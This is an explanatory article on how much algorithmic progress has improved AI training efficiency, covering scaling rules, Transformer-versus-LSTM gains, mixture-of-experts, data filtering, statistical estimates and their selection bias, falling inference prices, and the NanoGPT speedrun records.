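A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the number of parameters and the amount of text should grow in about equal proportion, a rule named after Chinchilla, a model they trained. Later researchers attributed Kaplan's result partly to the small size of his team's models and to how the team counted parameters.

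Under Kaplan's rule, a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla formula that Gundlach and colleagues use, the factors are 2.8 and 3.5. The two recommendations nearly agree at the sizes Kaplan's team studied, but they differ more as compute grows beyond that. At 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens of text, while the Chinchilla formula gives 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens.

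Gundlach and colleagues assume that the Chinchilla formula correctly predicts loss, and calculate how much compute a developer following Kaplan's rule would waste. Their equation gives these gains from switching:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from switching to Chinchilla's split |
|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.1 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 |
| 10^24 | 18 |

The calculated gain over Kaplan's rule keeps rising with scale because the rule's error grows. Once developers have corrected that error, however, larger runs bring them no further progress from this source. Gundlach and colleagues also don't know how many developers followed the rule before 2022, so the historical benefit may have been smaller.

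### Reconstructing the gains up to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model's training budget in 2023:

| Change | Gain | Share of total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers with Kaplan's split | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes with a constant gain | 2.6 | 12% |

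The gains multiply to about 3,360, and the two changes that depend on computing scale account for 88 percent of the total in logarithmic terms. The gain of 2.6 combines a measured gain of 1.33 from the Retro to the modern Transformer with an assumed gain of 2 from mixture-of-experts models.

Many discussions of this work quote a total of 6,930, which comes from an earlier version. Gundlach and colleagues revised that number in November 2026, but it still appears in the abstract they presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

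The new total corresponds to a 2.1-fold gain each year from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues' statistical estimate of a 22,000-fold total gain is 6.5 times larger. Better data and tokenizers and many small unmeasured changes could explain the difference, as could a modest error in the exponents.

Someone training small models would have seen much less progress. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would bring over ten years.

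The total also depends on which model's budget the comparison starts from. The figure of 3,360 appears to start from the newer model's budget. If we start from the LSTM's budget, as in Gundlach and colleagues' own definition of compute-equivalent gain, the same fits give a total of about 600.

### Why the reference algorithm matters

If a company trained the same kind of Transformer every year with about four times as much compute as the year before, its advantage over an LSTM trained with the same compute would grow every year, because the gap between the two architectures widens with scale. A researcher who used LSTMs as the reference algorithm would record steady algorithmic progress, even though the company never changed its method.

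Gundlach and colleagues calculated the compute-equivalent gain for a series of modern Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers. The gain grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2 relative to dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token.

The growing gain over LSTMs is real in the sense that a company that had stuck with them would have fallen further behind each year. But it doesn't measure how often researchers found new improvements, and the gain would stop growing if training budgets did. To separate the effect of new improvements from that of larger budgets, we would need to compare each year's methods with the previous year's at the same budget.

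### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest runs in these experiments used a little over 10^17 FLOP, and the reconstruction extends the lines by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 percent in either direction, keeping the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860, and the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of it across that range. We can therefore be much more confident that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale than about how large it was by 2023.

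The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. Their LSTMs had a single layer at every size, although a two-layer version did worse. In the largest one, about 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters were in the table that converts tokens into numbers, leaving only about 1.2 million to process the text. The LSTMs' training also sent error signals back through only 32 tokens, while the Transformers could use passages of 128. Better settings could make the LSTM's line steeper, and even a small change in slope would make a large difference at 10^22 FLOP.

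Published results on machine translation provide a rough check on these extrapolated gains. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares the first Transformers with their strongest rivals. One Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP did at least as well as a rival trained with 7.7 × 10^19, a 23-fold gain. A larger one trained with 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP roughly matched a group of convolutional networks trained with 1.2 × 10^21, a 52-fold gain. At the rivals' compute levels, Gundlach and colleagues' fitted lines predict gains of about 90-fold and 190-fold. This is a reason to suspect that the extrapolated gains are too high, though it doesn't refute the fits, because the rivals weren't plain LSTMs and translation is a narrower task.

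These findings all concern pre-training loss. The reconstruction leaves out post-training and ends in 2023, before reasoning models appeared, so it covers only part of what has made AI systems more capable.

### Finding scale-dependent changes in small experiments

Sanderson and colleagues also trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters to see how the gains from several changes varied with size. They expected the first three changes below to help equally at all sizes, and the last two, which simplify attention to save memory or computation, to help mainly in large models.

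| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The first three changes kept almost all of their separate gains when combined. Multiplying those gains predicts a combined gain of 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger one, close to the measured 3.48 and 1.80. But the combined gain roughly halved when the model doubled in size, so the value of these changes appears to depend on scale.

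The results for the two attention changes are hard to interpret. In the larger model, both changes led to a lower final loss than the baseline, so their gains should be at least 1 by Sanderson and colleagues' definition, but the reported gains are 0.93 and 0.96. The experiment used only two model sizes and trained both for the same number of steps, so it provides better evidence that gains vary than it does for classifying changes into types.

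Smaller training runs can also reveal good ideas whose value depends on scale. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an article about the same research, Josephson (2025) argued that the most important advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Yet the first Transformers already had a clear lead at around 10^19 FLOP, about ten million times less than the largest training runs now use. By training a series of small models, researchers can sometimes detect that a method improves faster with scale, even when it performs worse than the alternative at every size they test.

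Josephson accepts that laboratories can extrapolate from smaller runs, but points out that an experiment they now call small may use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips. The scale needed to test an idea probably varies a lot from one idea to another. A method with a steeper scaling line is easy to spot if its line already lies below the old method's, but much harder to spot if it starts above and the slopes differ by only a few thousandths.

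### Mixture-of-experts models

Gundlach and colleagues assume a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which is probably too low for large training runs. In these models, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A model can therefore have a very large number of parameters without using them all on every token.

*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters, trained at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. The researchers used formulas fitted to earlier runs to set the learning rate, batch size, model size and amount of text separately for mixture-of-experts and dense models. The advantage of mixture-of-experts models grew with compute and with the share of experts left idle. Their formula predicts a more than sevenfold advantage at 10^22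 FLOP for a design that uses about 3 percent of its experts at a time.

The researchers then tested the prediction on a pair of larger models. The mixture-of-experts model had 17.5 billion parameters but used only about 0.85 billion per token, while the dense model used all of its 6.1 billion. After training on the same trillion tokens, the mixture-of-experts model had a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on benchmarks, while using about one seventh of the compute.

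A sevenfold gain in operations may not cut costs sevenfold, because the chips still have to store all 17.5 billion parameters and pass data between the experts. But training both models on the same text may understate the gain. A commenter on *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, notes that mixture-of-experts models do best with more text per active parameter than dense ones. The commenter interprets another set of experiments as showing a gain of about threefold from using one expert in 8, and about sixfold from using one in 32.

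Estimates of how fast the advantage grows differ widely. Forethought cites a study that estimates a 20-fold gain at only 10^20 FLOP. Tian and colleagues' formula implies that the advantage grows more slowly, by a factor of about 1.6 for every hundredfold increase in compute.

Replacing the assumed gain of 2 with 7 in the reconstruction for 2023 raises the total from 3,360 to about 12,000, if the gains still multiply. Scale-dependent changes then account for about 97 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. Growth measured against dense Transformers is also no longer zero. With training compute growing about fourfold a year, Tian and colleagues' formula implies that the gain over dense models would rise by about 15 percent a year without any new method.

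### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning may depend on scale even more strongly, but there is less evidence for this. Developers use it to train reasoning models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely, so a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from.

Suppose a small model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts and a larger one solves it once in 20. With 64 attempts per problem, the small model has less than a 1 percent chance of finding a solution to learn from, while the larger one has a 96 percent chance. The same training method could therefore be nearly useless for the small model and very effective for the larger one.

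Forethought reports that several studies fit this picture, with small models plateauing well below larger ones. But nobody has cleanly measured how the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues did for pre-training. Reinforcement learning comes late in development, so its effect also depends on the earlier training and the choice of data. Its main value may be helping models with unfamiliar tasks, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that.

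### Data filtering may lose value with scale

Some improvements, such as filtering training data, help less as compute grows. Developers usually filter web pages before training to remove repetitive, badly written or otherwise unhelpful text. With little compute, they can train a model on only a fraction of the available text, so it makes sense to choose the best. With a lot of compute, the filtered text soon runs out and they have to reuse it, and the model learns less from each repetition.

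Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, found that the best amount of filtering depended on training length for models trained on captioned images. In their shortest runs, keeping only the highest-quality 10 to 20 percent of the data gave the best results, and keeping 40 percent gave the worst. In runs 20 times as long, the order reversed.

With enough compute, language models may do better when even the worst text is kept in their training data. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The strictest kept only 2.1 percent of the text. They trained models of different sizes on the sample and each filtered version until the loss stopped improving or their computing budget ran out. At low compute, the unfiltered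 sample gave the worst results. But models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on it than on any filtered version.

Larger models seem better at separating useful text from useless text. Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words in random order to the sample. This made a model with 15 million parameters worse, but a model with 330 million eventually did better with most amounts of scrambled text than with none. The scrambled text presumably helped because words that belong together still appeared in the same document.

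AI companies may still benefit from filtering now. A model with a billion parameters began to do better on unfiltered text than on text from one standard filter after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, but only after about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion tokens. Extending the trend to an archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would become the better choice at about 10^30 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times their estimate of 5 × 10^26 for the largest pre-training runs. The estimate for the archive is very uncertain because the archive is 24,000 times as large as their largest sample.

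Strict data filters could lose their advantage over looser ones as models get larger, because they leave less text to train on. One widely used filter leaves about 3.8 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, while a dense model with a trillion parameters would need about 20 trillion under the Chinchilla rule. Patel and Han measured their 12-fold gain from better datasets at 10^19 FLOP, where a model trained by the same rule needs only about 6 billion tokens, so a developer can be very selective. A company training a far larger model may have to either repeat good text or add worse text, so the same datasets could give it a much smaller gain.

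## Statistical estimates of total algorithmic progress

Experiments can measure only the changes that someone chooses to test. To estimate total progress, including changes that companies keep secret, researchers compare existing models to see how much less training compute newer ones need to match older ones. Their central estimates range from about a 1.7-fold reduction per year to about a 60-fold reduction. The estimates vary so much mainly because methods improved at the same time as training runs grew, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

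### Two ways to estimate a total

The simpler method fixes a level of capability and tracks the least compute any model has used to reach it. Suppose the first model to score 60 percent on some test used 8 × 10^24 FLOP in 2023, another reached that score with 2 × 10^24 in 2024, and a third with 5 × 10^23 in 2025. The required compute fell fourfold a year, which is the estimated rate of progress.

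One inefficiently trained model can distort the result. If the first developer had used 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the same calculation would give an eightfold gain a year, even though the later methods would be no better. In an extreme case mentioned in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million times, over a year.

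The other method fits a formula to many models at once, with capability depending on both compute and release date. Three invented models show how it works:

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2022 | 10^23 | 40 |
| B | 2022 | 10^24 | 50 |
| C | 2024 | 10^24 | 60 |

A and B use methods from the same year, so ten times as much compute adds 10 points. B and C use the same compute, so better methods added 10 points in two years, or 5 a year. If multiplying compute by 10 adds 10 points, multiplying it by √10 adds 5, so the methods became about 3.2 times as efficient each year.

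Real data seldom include three such convenient models. Suppose we had only model A and a 2024 model that used 10^25 FLOP and scored 70. Two different explanations would fit these models perfectly. The 30-point difference could come entirely from compute, at 15 points for each tenfold increase, with no progress in methods. Or each tenfold increase could add 5 points and better methods 10 points a year, which would mean a hundredfold gain in efficiency every year.

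### The first estimates

Hernandez and Brown (2020) used the fixed-capability method for image recognition. They rebuilt 15 popular models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the network Hinton's team used to win the 2012 contest, had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Epoch AI explains that the result depends heavily on the chosen performance level. Early models can reach an easy level with a bit more compute, so later algorithms seem to have added little. They might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard level, so nearly all the progress is attributed to better algorithms.

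Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a formula to about a hundred image models. They found that better algorithms doubled effective compute every nine months, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months. Using Shapley values, they attributed about 45 percent of the progress in accuracy to more compute, 45 percent to better algorithms and 10 percent to more data. Their analysis treats all algorithmic changes as a single input, so it does not show how those changes combine.

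Ho and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress in language models using more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months.

People often quote the result as a 22,000-fold total gain over those 11 years, which corresponds to a halving time of about nine months. A halving time of eight months would give about 93,000-fold, so a difference of one month changes the total fourfold. Across the full interval, the total ranges from 64-fold at the slow end to about 7 × 10^19 at the fast end, which is implausible, so 22,000 should be treated as one point in an enormous range.

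### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer estimates mostly measure capability with benchmarks instead of loss, and capture some of the gains from post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It estimated the effect of compute from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four models trained using the same recipe. On average, ten times as much compute added 0.39 units of capability. Better methods added about 0.30 units a year to the leading models, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.30/0.39), or about 6, each year.

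Only 12 models determine the 0.39, and the three generations disagree. Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold yearly gain, and Llama 3.1 alone implies 20-fold. The researchers also tried other methods on the same capability scores:

| Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Compare models within each Llama generation | 6 | 1–50 |
| Compare all models, whatever their methods | 2.7 | 1.1–6.5 |
| Fit compute and release date together | 20 | 7–40 |
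| Track the compute needed for a fixed capability | 10 | 2–400 |

The estimate of 2.7 is probably too low, because models with more compute also tend to use newer methods, and this comparison attributes the gains from both to compute. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the group switched its capability index to a different statistical model in November 2026, so repeating these calculations now could give somewhat different results.

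Aaron Scher of MIRI tracked the compute needed to reach a range of fixed capability levels between 2023 and 2025. The requirement fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. The estimate for one level was 30,000-fold. Scher's best guess for this kind of catch-up progress is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 200-fold.

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, reviewed these results in Epoch AI's guide to software progress. His best guess for all training, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, though he says the guess might change from day to day. He cites gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. He estimates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year from this case, based on how MMLU scores rise with compute.

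| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Image recognition | 1.7 | None |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Image recognition | 2.5 | 1.4–8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, pre-training | 2.8 | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Language models, mostly pre-training | 3 | 2–40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | Language models, mostly pre-training | 6 | 1–50 |
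| Scher, 2025 | Catching up with existing capabilities | 20 | 2–200 |
| Ho, 2026 | Language models, all training | 10 | 2–50 |

The later estimates are higher. Progress may have sped up, but the later studies also measured progress differently, using benchmarks instead of loss and counting more of the training process.

### Selection bias

Ho and colleagues' formula has a weakness that affects most estimates from existing models. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains it in roughly these steps:

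1. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year.
2. In reality some are ahead of others, and the data don't show which.
3. Developers decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work, for instance in small experiments.
4. The hidden differences in methods are therefore correlated with the amounts of compute and data, so the formula credits those amounts with part of what the methods did, or gives them too little credit.

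Suppose ten times as much compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and better methods add 5 points a year, which is equivalent to using 3.2 times as much compute. If developers with worse methods use more compute to make up for them, a model with ten times the compute might score only 6 points higher. An analyst who takes those 6 points as the effect of compute will estimate that a year of better methods is equivalent to 10^(5/6), or 6.8, times as much compute. If the developers with the best methods also have the biggest budgets, the difference might be 14 points, and the estimate would fall to 2.3 times.

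Whitfill considers bias in either direction plausible. A company with good engineers may have better methods and more data, but a company that is already ahead may see no need for the largest possible training run. In simulations using the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues, a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year was estimated as 16.5 percent or 93 percent, depending on the direction of the bias.

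Some evidence suggests that the bias inflated the original estimate. In experiments that held methods fixed, the data part of the loss shrank with an exponent of about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' formula. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so Whitfill calculated, as a rough first pass, that the estimate may be about nine times too high.

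The factor of nine divides the logarithm of the growth rate, so a threefold yearly gain would become 3^(1/9), or about 1.13, and the 22,000-fold total would become about 3. A total that small is hard to believe, because Gundlach and colleagues found in experiments that Transformers alone were six to eight times as efficient as LSTMs, even in small models. Whitfill warns that the exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the models in their dataset. The full correction is therefore probably far too large, but the published intervals are too narrow because they leave out this source of error.

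Comparing models within one family, as in the Llama calculation, avoids part of the problem because the methods stay the same. Whitfill recommends experiments, or cases where a developer's compute changed for reasons unrelated to its methods. A late delivery of chips might be an example.

### Why falling prices measure something else

The price of a given level of performance has fallen faster than most estimates of training efficiency would suggest. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

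Some prices fell much faster than that. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of GPQA Diamond, an exam with PhD-level science questions. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent cost about 30 cents a question with one of OpenAI's o3 models. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the fall at roughly 725-fold, or more than 80-fold a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that prices per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

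These are prices for running a model, while a compute-equivalent gain concerns the compute needed to train it. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a developer replaces a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens with a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion tokens. The new model costs about a fifth as much per token to run, but it took five times as much compute to train.

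Hardware and competition affect prices too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. It attributed about a threefold fall a year to better algorithms, after looking only at open models to limit the effect of competition and dividing by the fall in hardware prices.

### How much of the total is better data

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is better training data. Developers used to train on web pages with little filtering. Now they pay experts to write examples, and they use AI models to generate text aimed at the skills they want. Millidge points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's much weaker Llama 2, and he attributes almost all of the difference in capability to data. Developers' spending fits this view,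 since Surge AI, which sells training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue, according to Epoch AI's guide.

In Patel and Han's grid of recipes and datasets, better data gave a larger gain than better recipes, which supports Millidge's argument. But better data can explain less of Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold total than of the progress on benchmarks. They measured loss on fixed texts, and training on thousands of exam-style questions does little to help a model predict a Wikipedia article.

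*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also found that leaving out distilled models made little difference. It estimated algorithmic progress at about 5-fold a year with them and 6-fold without them. But developers often don't disclose distillation, so the second estimate probably still included some distilled models.

Data improvements can also make multiplying gains misleading. Suppose better mathematics data gives a tenfold gain in compute efficiency on a mathematics benchmark, and better programming data later gives a tenfold gain on a programming benchmark. Multiplying the two would suggest a hundredfold gain, but the model is only ten times as efficient at each skill.

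### Byrnes's five kinds of progress

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, goes further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* and divides progress since the first large Transformers into five kinds:

- Learning algorithms, such as network designs and optimisers. Apart from the Transformer itself and well-chosen settings, Byrnes guesses that these have made training less than 10 times as efficient since 2018, or about 30 percent a year.
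- Methods for handling long passages of text, which the original Transformer couldn't do without running short of memory. Byrnes thinks these are very important but doesn't know how to put a number on them.
- Optimisations for particular hardware, such as FlashAttention. These might make a hasty early program 20 times as fast, and a program that engineers have already worked on for months perhaps 3 times as fast.
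- Better data, including distillation.
- Changes that are hard to express as efficiency, such as training models to reason at length, to handle images or to use tools.

Hardware optimisation can yield only limited gains. If a training run already uses 40 percent of its chips' theoretical speed, further improvements in utilisation can make it at most 2.5 times faster, however many there are. A commenter on Byrnes's post collected published utilisation figures of 30 percent for a system running on a single chip in 2019, 46 percent for Google's PaLM in 2022, and 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1 in 2024. Much of the engineering work in this period only kept utilisation steady as the clusters grew.

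Other commenters object to the fifth category. If a small model trained to reason matches a much larger one that wasn't, we can express the difference as a compute-equivalent gain. Epoch AI's guide estimates this gain at roughly tenfold for early reasoning models on some science and mathematics benchmarks. But Byrnes has a point when the old method couldn't realistically do the task with any amount of compute.

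Byrnes wrote the post quickly and describes himself as far from an expert. He based many of his numbers on small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Commenters listed more than a dozen newer techniques from DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi models that those experiments didn't cover. Byrnes allowed for some of them by raising his guess for the gain from learning algorithms from 3–5x to 10x.

### The cost of matching GPT-2

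Byrnes checks his division against a real case. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's chips for 168 hours. At $8 per chip-hour, that cost about $43,000. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open project, matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after three hours of training on eight Nvidia chips, for $73. The cost had fallen about 600-fold, which Byrnes splits up as follows:

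| Source | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Optimisations for the hardware | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |
| Total | 600 | 100% |

The hardware factor comes from a trend of about 30 percent more computation per dollar each year, which compounds to about 6 over seven years (1.3^7). That leaves a factor of 100 for everything else. Byrnes didn't measure how this divides into 5, 2.5 and 8. He chose plausible numbers that multiply to the right total, so the table isn't evidence that the gains multiply.

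The remaining factor of 100, which is more informative, amounts to 1.9-fold a year over seven years from methods and data together, or 1.4-fold a year without data. Ho's best guess of tenfold a year would have produced a ten-million-fold gain over the same period.

Several things could explain the difference. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the comparison leaves out the biggest change in architecture. It was also small by current standards, and some improvements help more in larger training runs. Progress may have been slower before 2023. Nanochat may not be the cheapest way to match GPT-2, so the true fall in cost could be larger. Still, this case makes it hard to believe that methods have improved tenfold a year at every level of capability.

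### Amodei's compute multipliers

Amodei guesses that algorithmic progress now brings a gain of about fourfold a year. He recalls that his team's 2020 paper implied about 1.68-fold a year, the rate Hernandez and Brown found. A fourfold gain in a year would take about eight of the 1.2-fold improvements he describes, or two of the 2-fold ones, if their gains multiply in full.

Byrnes finds this baffling because he thinks Amodei's account must imply a gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years, while his own list of learning algorithms gives less than tenfold. Commenters replied that Amodei gave fourfold as today's rate, so compounding it over seven years is unfair. Byrnes accepts that the rate may have risen a little, but doubts that this explains much of the gap.

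He suspects double counting. Suppose a company triples its number of chips, and the extra communication between them cuts utilisation from 60 to 40 percent. Its engineers then improve the software to bring utilisation back to 60 percent. The company can now do three times as much computation, but if it counts a threefold gain from chips and a 1.5-fold gain from software, it will report a 4.5-fold gain.

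Amodei can see unpublished experiments, and Byrnes admits knowing far less than Amodei about training language models. But Amodei doesn't list the improvements or explain how the company measured them. His figure could include better data, or gains from different training setups that no single system combined. Without a breakdown, it is best to treat the fourfold rate as an informed estimate of the total and as weaker evidence about how the individual gains combine.

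### What a total implies about stacking

A large total rules out the simple addition of small gains. If each change added 20% of the original system's efficiency, a 22,000-fold gain would require about 110,000 changes. If each change instead multiplied efficiency by 1.2, 55 would be enough. Even the 100-fold gain since GPT-2 would take about 500 changes by addition, compared with 25 by multiplication. Researchers could hardly have found as many useful changes as addition requires, so the gains must have compounded to some extent, or a few must have been very large.

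This conclusion depends on the total being large. If selection bias inflated the estimate as much as Whitfill's rough calculation suggests, the true total would be about 3. Ten changes whose gains add could explain a total of that size as easily as six whose gains multiply.

We couldn't infer how well the gains stack from even a precise total. Fifty-five changes of 1.2-fold each would produce a 22,000-fold gain if they stacked fully, but so would 110 such changes that overlap in pairs, with each pair giving only one 1.2-fold gain. A few changes whose value grows with scale could also produce most of the total if companies kept increasing their compute. A laboratory that finds another 1.2-fold improvement could expect to keep all of it in the first case, but might get nothing from it in the second. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a record of one system on a fixed task, with a separate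 measurement for each change.

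## Speed contests and AI agents that search for improvements

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, nearly provides such a record. Contestants must reach a loss of 3.28 on web text that the model hasn't trained on, using one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The contest began in May 2024 with a program that took 45 minutes to train a copy of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Anyone can modify the current fastest program and submit a new version, which replaces it if it is faster.

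Each change therefore has to help a system that already contains the earlier ones. If someone has already fixed a defect, a second fix for it saves no time and can't set a record. This avoids the weak baselines that inflated many published gains. But as with successive versions of a solver, gains over the previous record don't show how much each change would have helped the original program.

### The sequence of records

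METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, which together made training 31 times as fast. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists every record from January 2025 to October 2026. The averages below are based on both sets of figures and exclude two re-timings of record 21.

| Records | Training time | Average cut in time per record |
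|---|---|---|
| 2–17 | 45 minutes to 214 seconds | 15% |
| 18–21 | 214 to 176 seconds | 4.8% |
| 22–41 | 181 to 141 seconds | 1.2% |
| 42–61 | 141 to 105 seconds | 1.5% |
| 62–81 | 105 to 82 seconds | 1.2% |
| 82–91 | 82 to 68 seconds | 1.9% |
| 92 | 68 to 40 seconds | 41% |
| 93 | 40 to 6.7 seconds | 83% |

The percentage gains shrank sharply after the first 20 or so records, then levelled off. From record 22 to record 91, the average cut in time stayed between 1 and 2 percent, while the program went from about 15 to 40 times its original speed. The gains therefore compounded. If each record had added the same amount of speed, the percentage gains would have fallen by nearly two thirds over that stretch.

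Steady gains per record don't mean steady gains per hour of work, though. Contestants can bundle several small changes into one record, and METR points out that failed attempts aren't recorded. The pace was also uneven over time. Training became about 15 times as fast in the first eight months, then the record stayed near three minutes until July 2025. One commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a contestant's account of what happened next, recalled having the impression that the contest had run its course.

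Some records undid all or part of an earlier change, so, as with Stockfish, the list of accepted changes is longer than the list of changes still in use. One contestant added a more elaborate set of connections between layers, which cut the time by 0.7 percent. Four records later, replacing those connections with a single saved value cut the time by another 0.8 percent. Another record made the model share one table between its input and its output, and two records later a contestant separated the tables again for the last third of training.

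### Two leaps in late 2026

Record 92 changed at least six things at once, including the optimiser, the number of layers, the precision of the arithmetic and how the program calculates loss early in training. Together, the changes made training 1.69 times as fast. If six changes contributed equally, each made training about 9 percent faster, far more than a typical record had for over a year.

This looks like an escape from a local optimum, though perhaps most of the improvement came from one of the six changes, a new component that looks up short sequences of tokens in a table with 84.6 million rows. In that case, the contest had lacked good components and was never stuck. Testing the six changes separately would show which explanation is right.

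Herman Brunborg's own record made much greater use of such sequences, called n-grams. The machine's ordinary processors had been mostly idle, so Brunborg used them to build a table of which tokens follow each n-gram in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. It reached the target loss in 6.7 seconds, a nearly sixfold speedup. All the earlier records since January 2025 had brought a combined 5.4-fold speedup.

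A related idea had already produced a much smaller gain in record 62, which added a table for looking up pairs of tokens and cut the time by 5.3 percent. That was a bigger cut than any of the previous 40 records had made. Someone extrapolating from those 40 would have had no reason to expect a sixfold gain about 30 records later.

The sixfold gain is hard to translate into capability. The test text includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice*, and an explanation of colour theory. A model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6 on these passages, while Brunborg's has a loss of 0.03 to 0.19 because it can look up what comes next. Most of the gain comes from more common phrases, such as birthday wishes and advertisements. Predicting them well does lower the loss, but a model that reaches a loss of 3.28 partly by lookup may do worse than GPT-2 on tasks where lookup doesn't help.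 Part of the speed-up also comes from using processors that earlier contestants had left idle, so it isn't purely a better result from the same computation.

### General methods and tuning to the contest

*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* ranks the improvements made between July and October 2025 by how widely they might apply. Its author, a contestant, made most of them. Ten changes to the learning method saved about 19 seconds, and six engineering changes saved about 9.

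The top item on the first list is a change in how the program feeds text to the chips. Each chip now gets the openings of at least 16 documents at every step. Before, a single long document could make up a quarter of the text in a step, so the model learned from a lopsided sample. This change should help other small training runs too. The bottom item on the engineering list is a change in the number of certain parameters from 64 to 56 or 72. It saved about 1.5 seconds, probably because of how eight chips divide up their memory, and a company with different machines could expect no gain from it.

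Other records depended even more on the contest's details. One cut the time 0.6 percent by fitting a limit in the program to the documents in the contest's dataset. Another cut it 0.4 percent by stopping the model from predicting impossible continuations during the final test.

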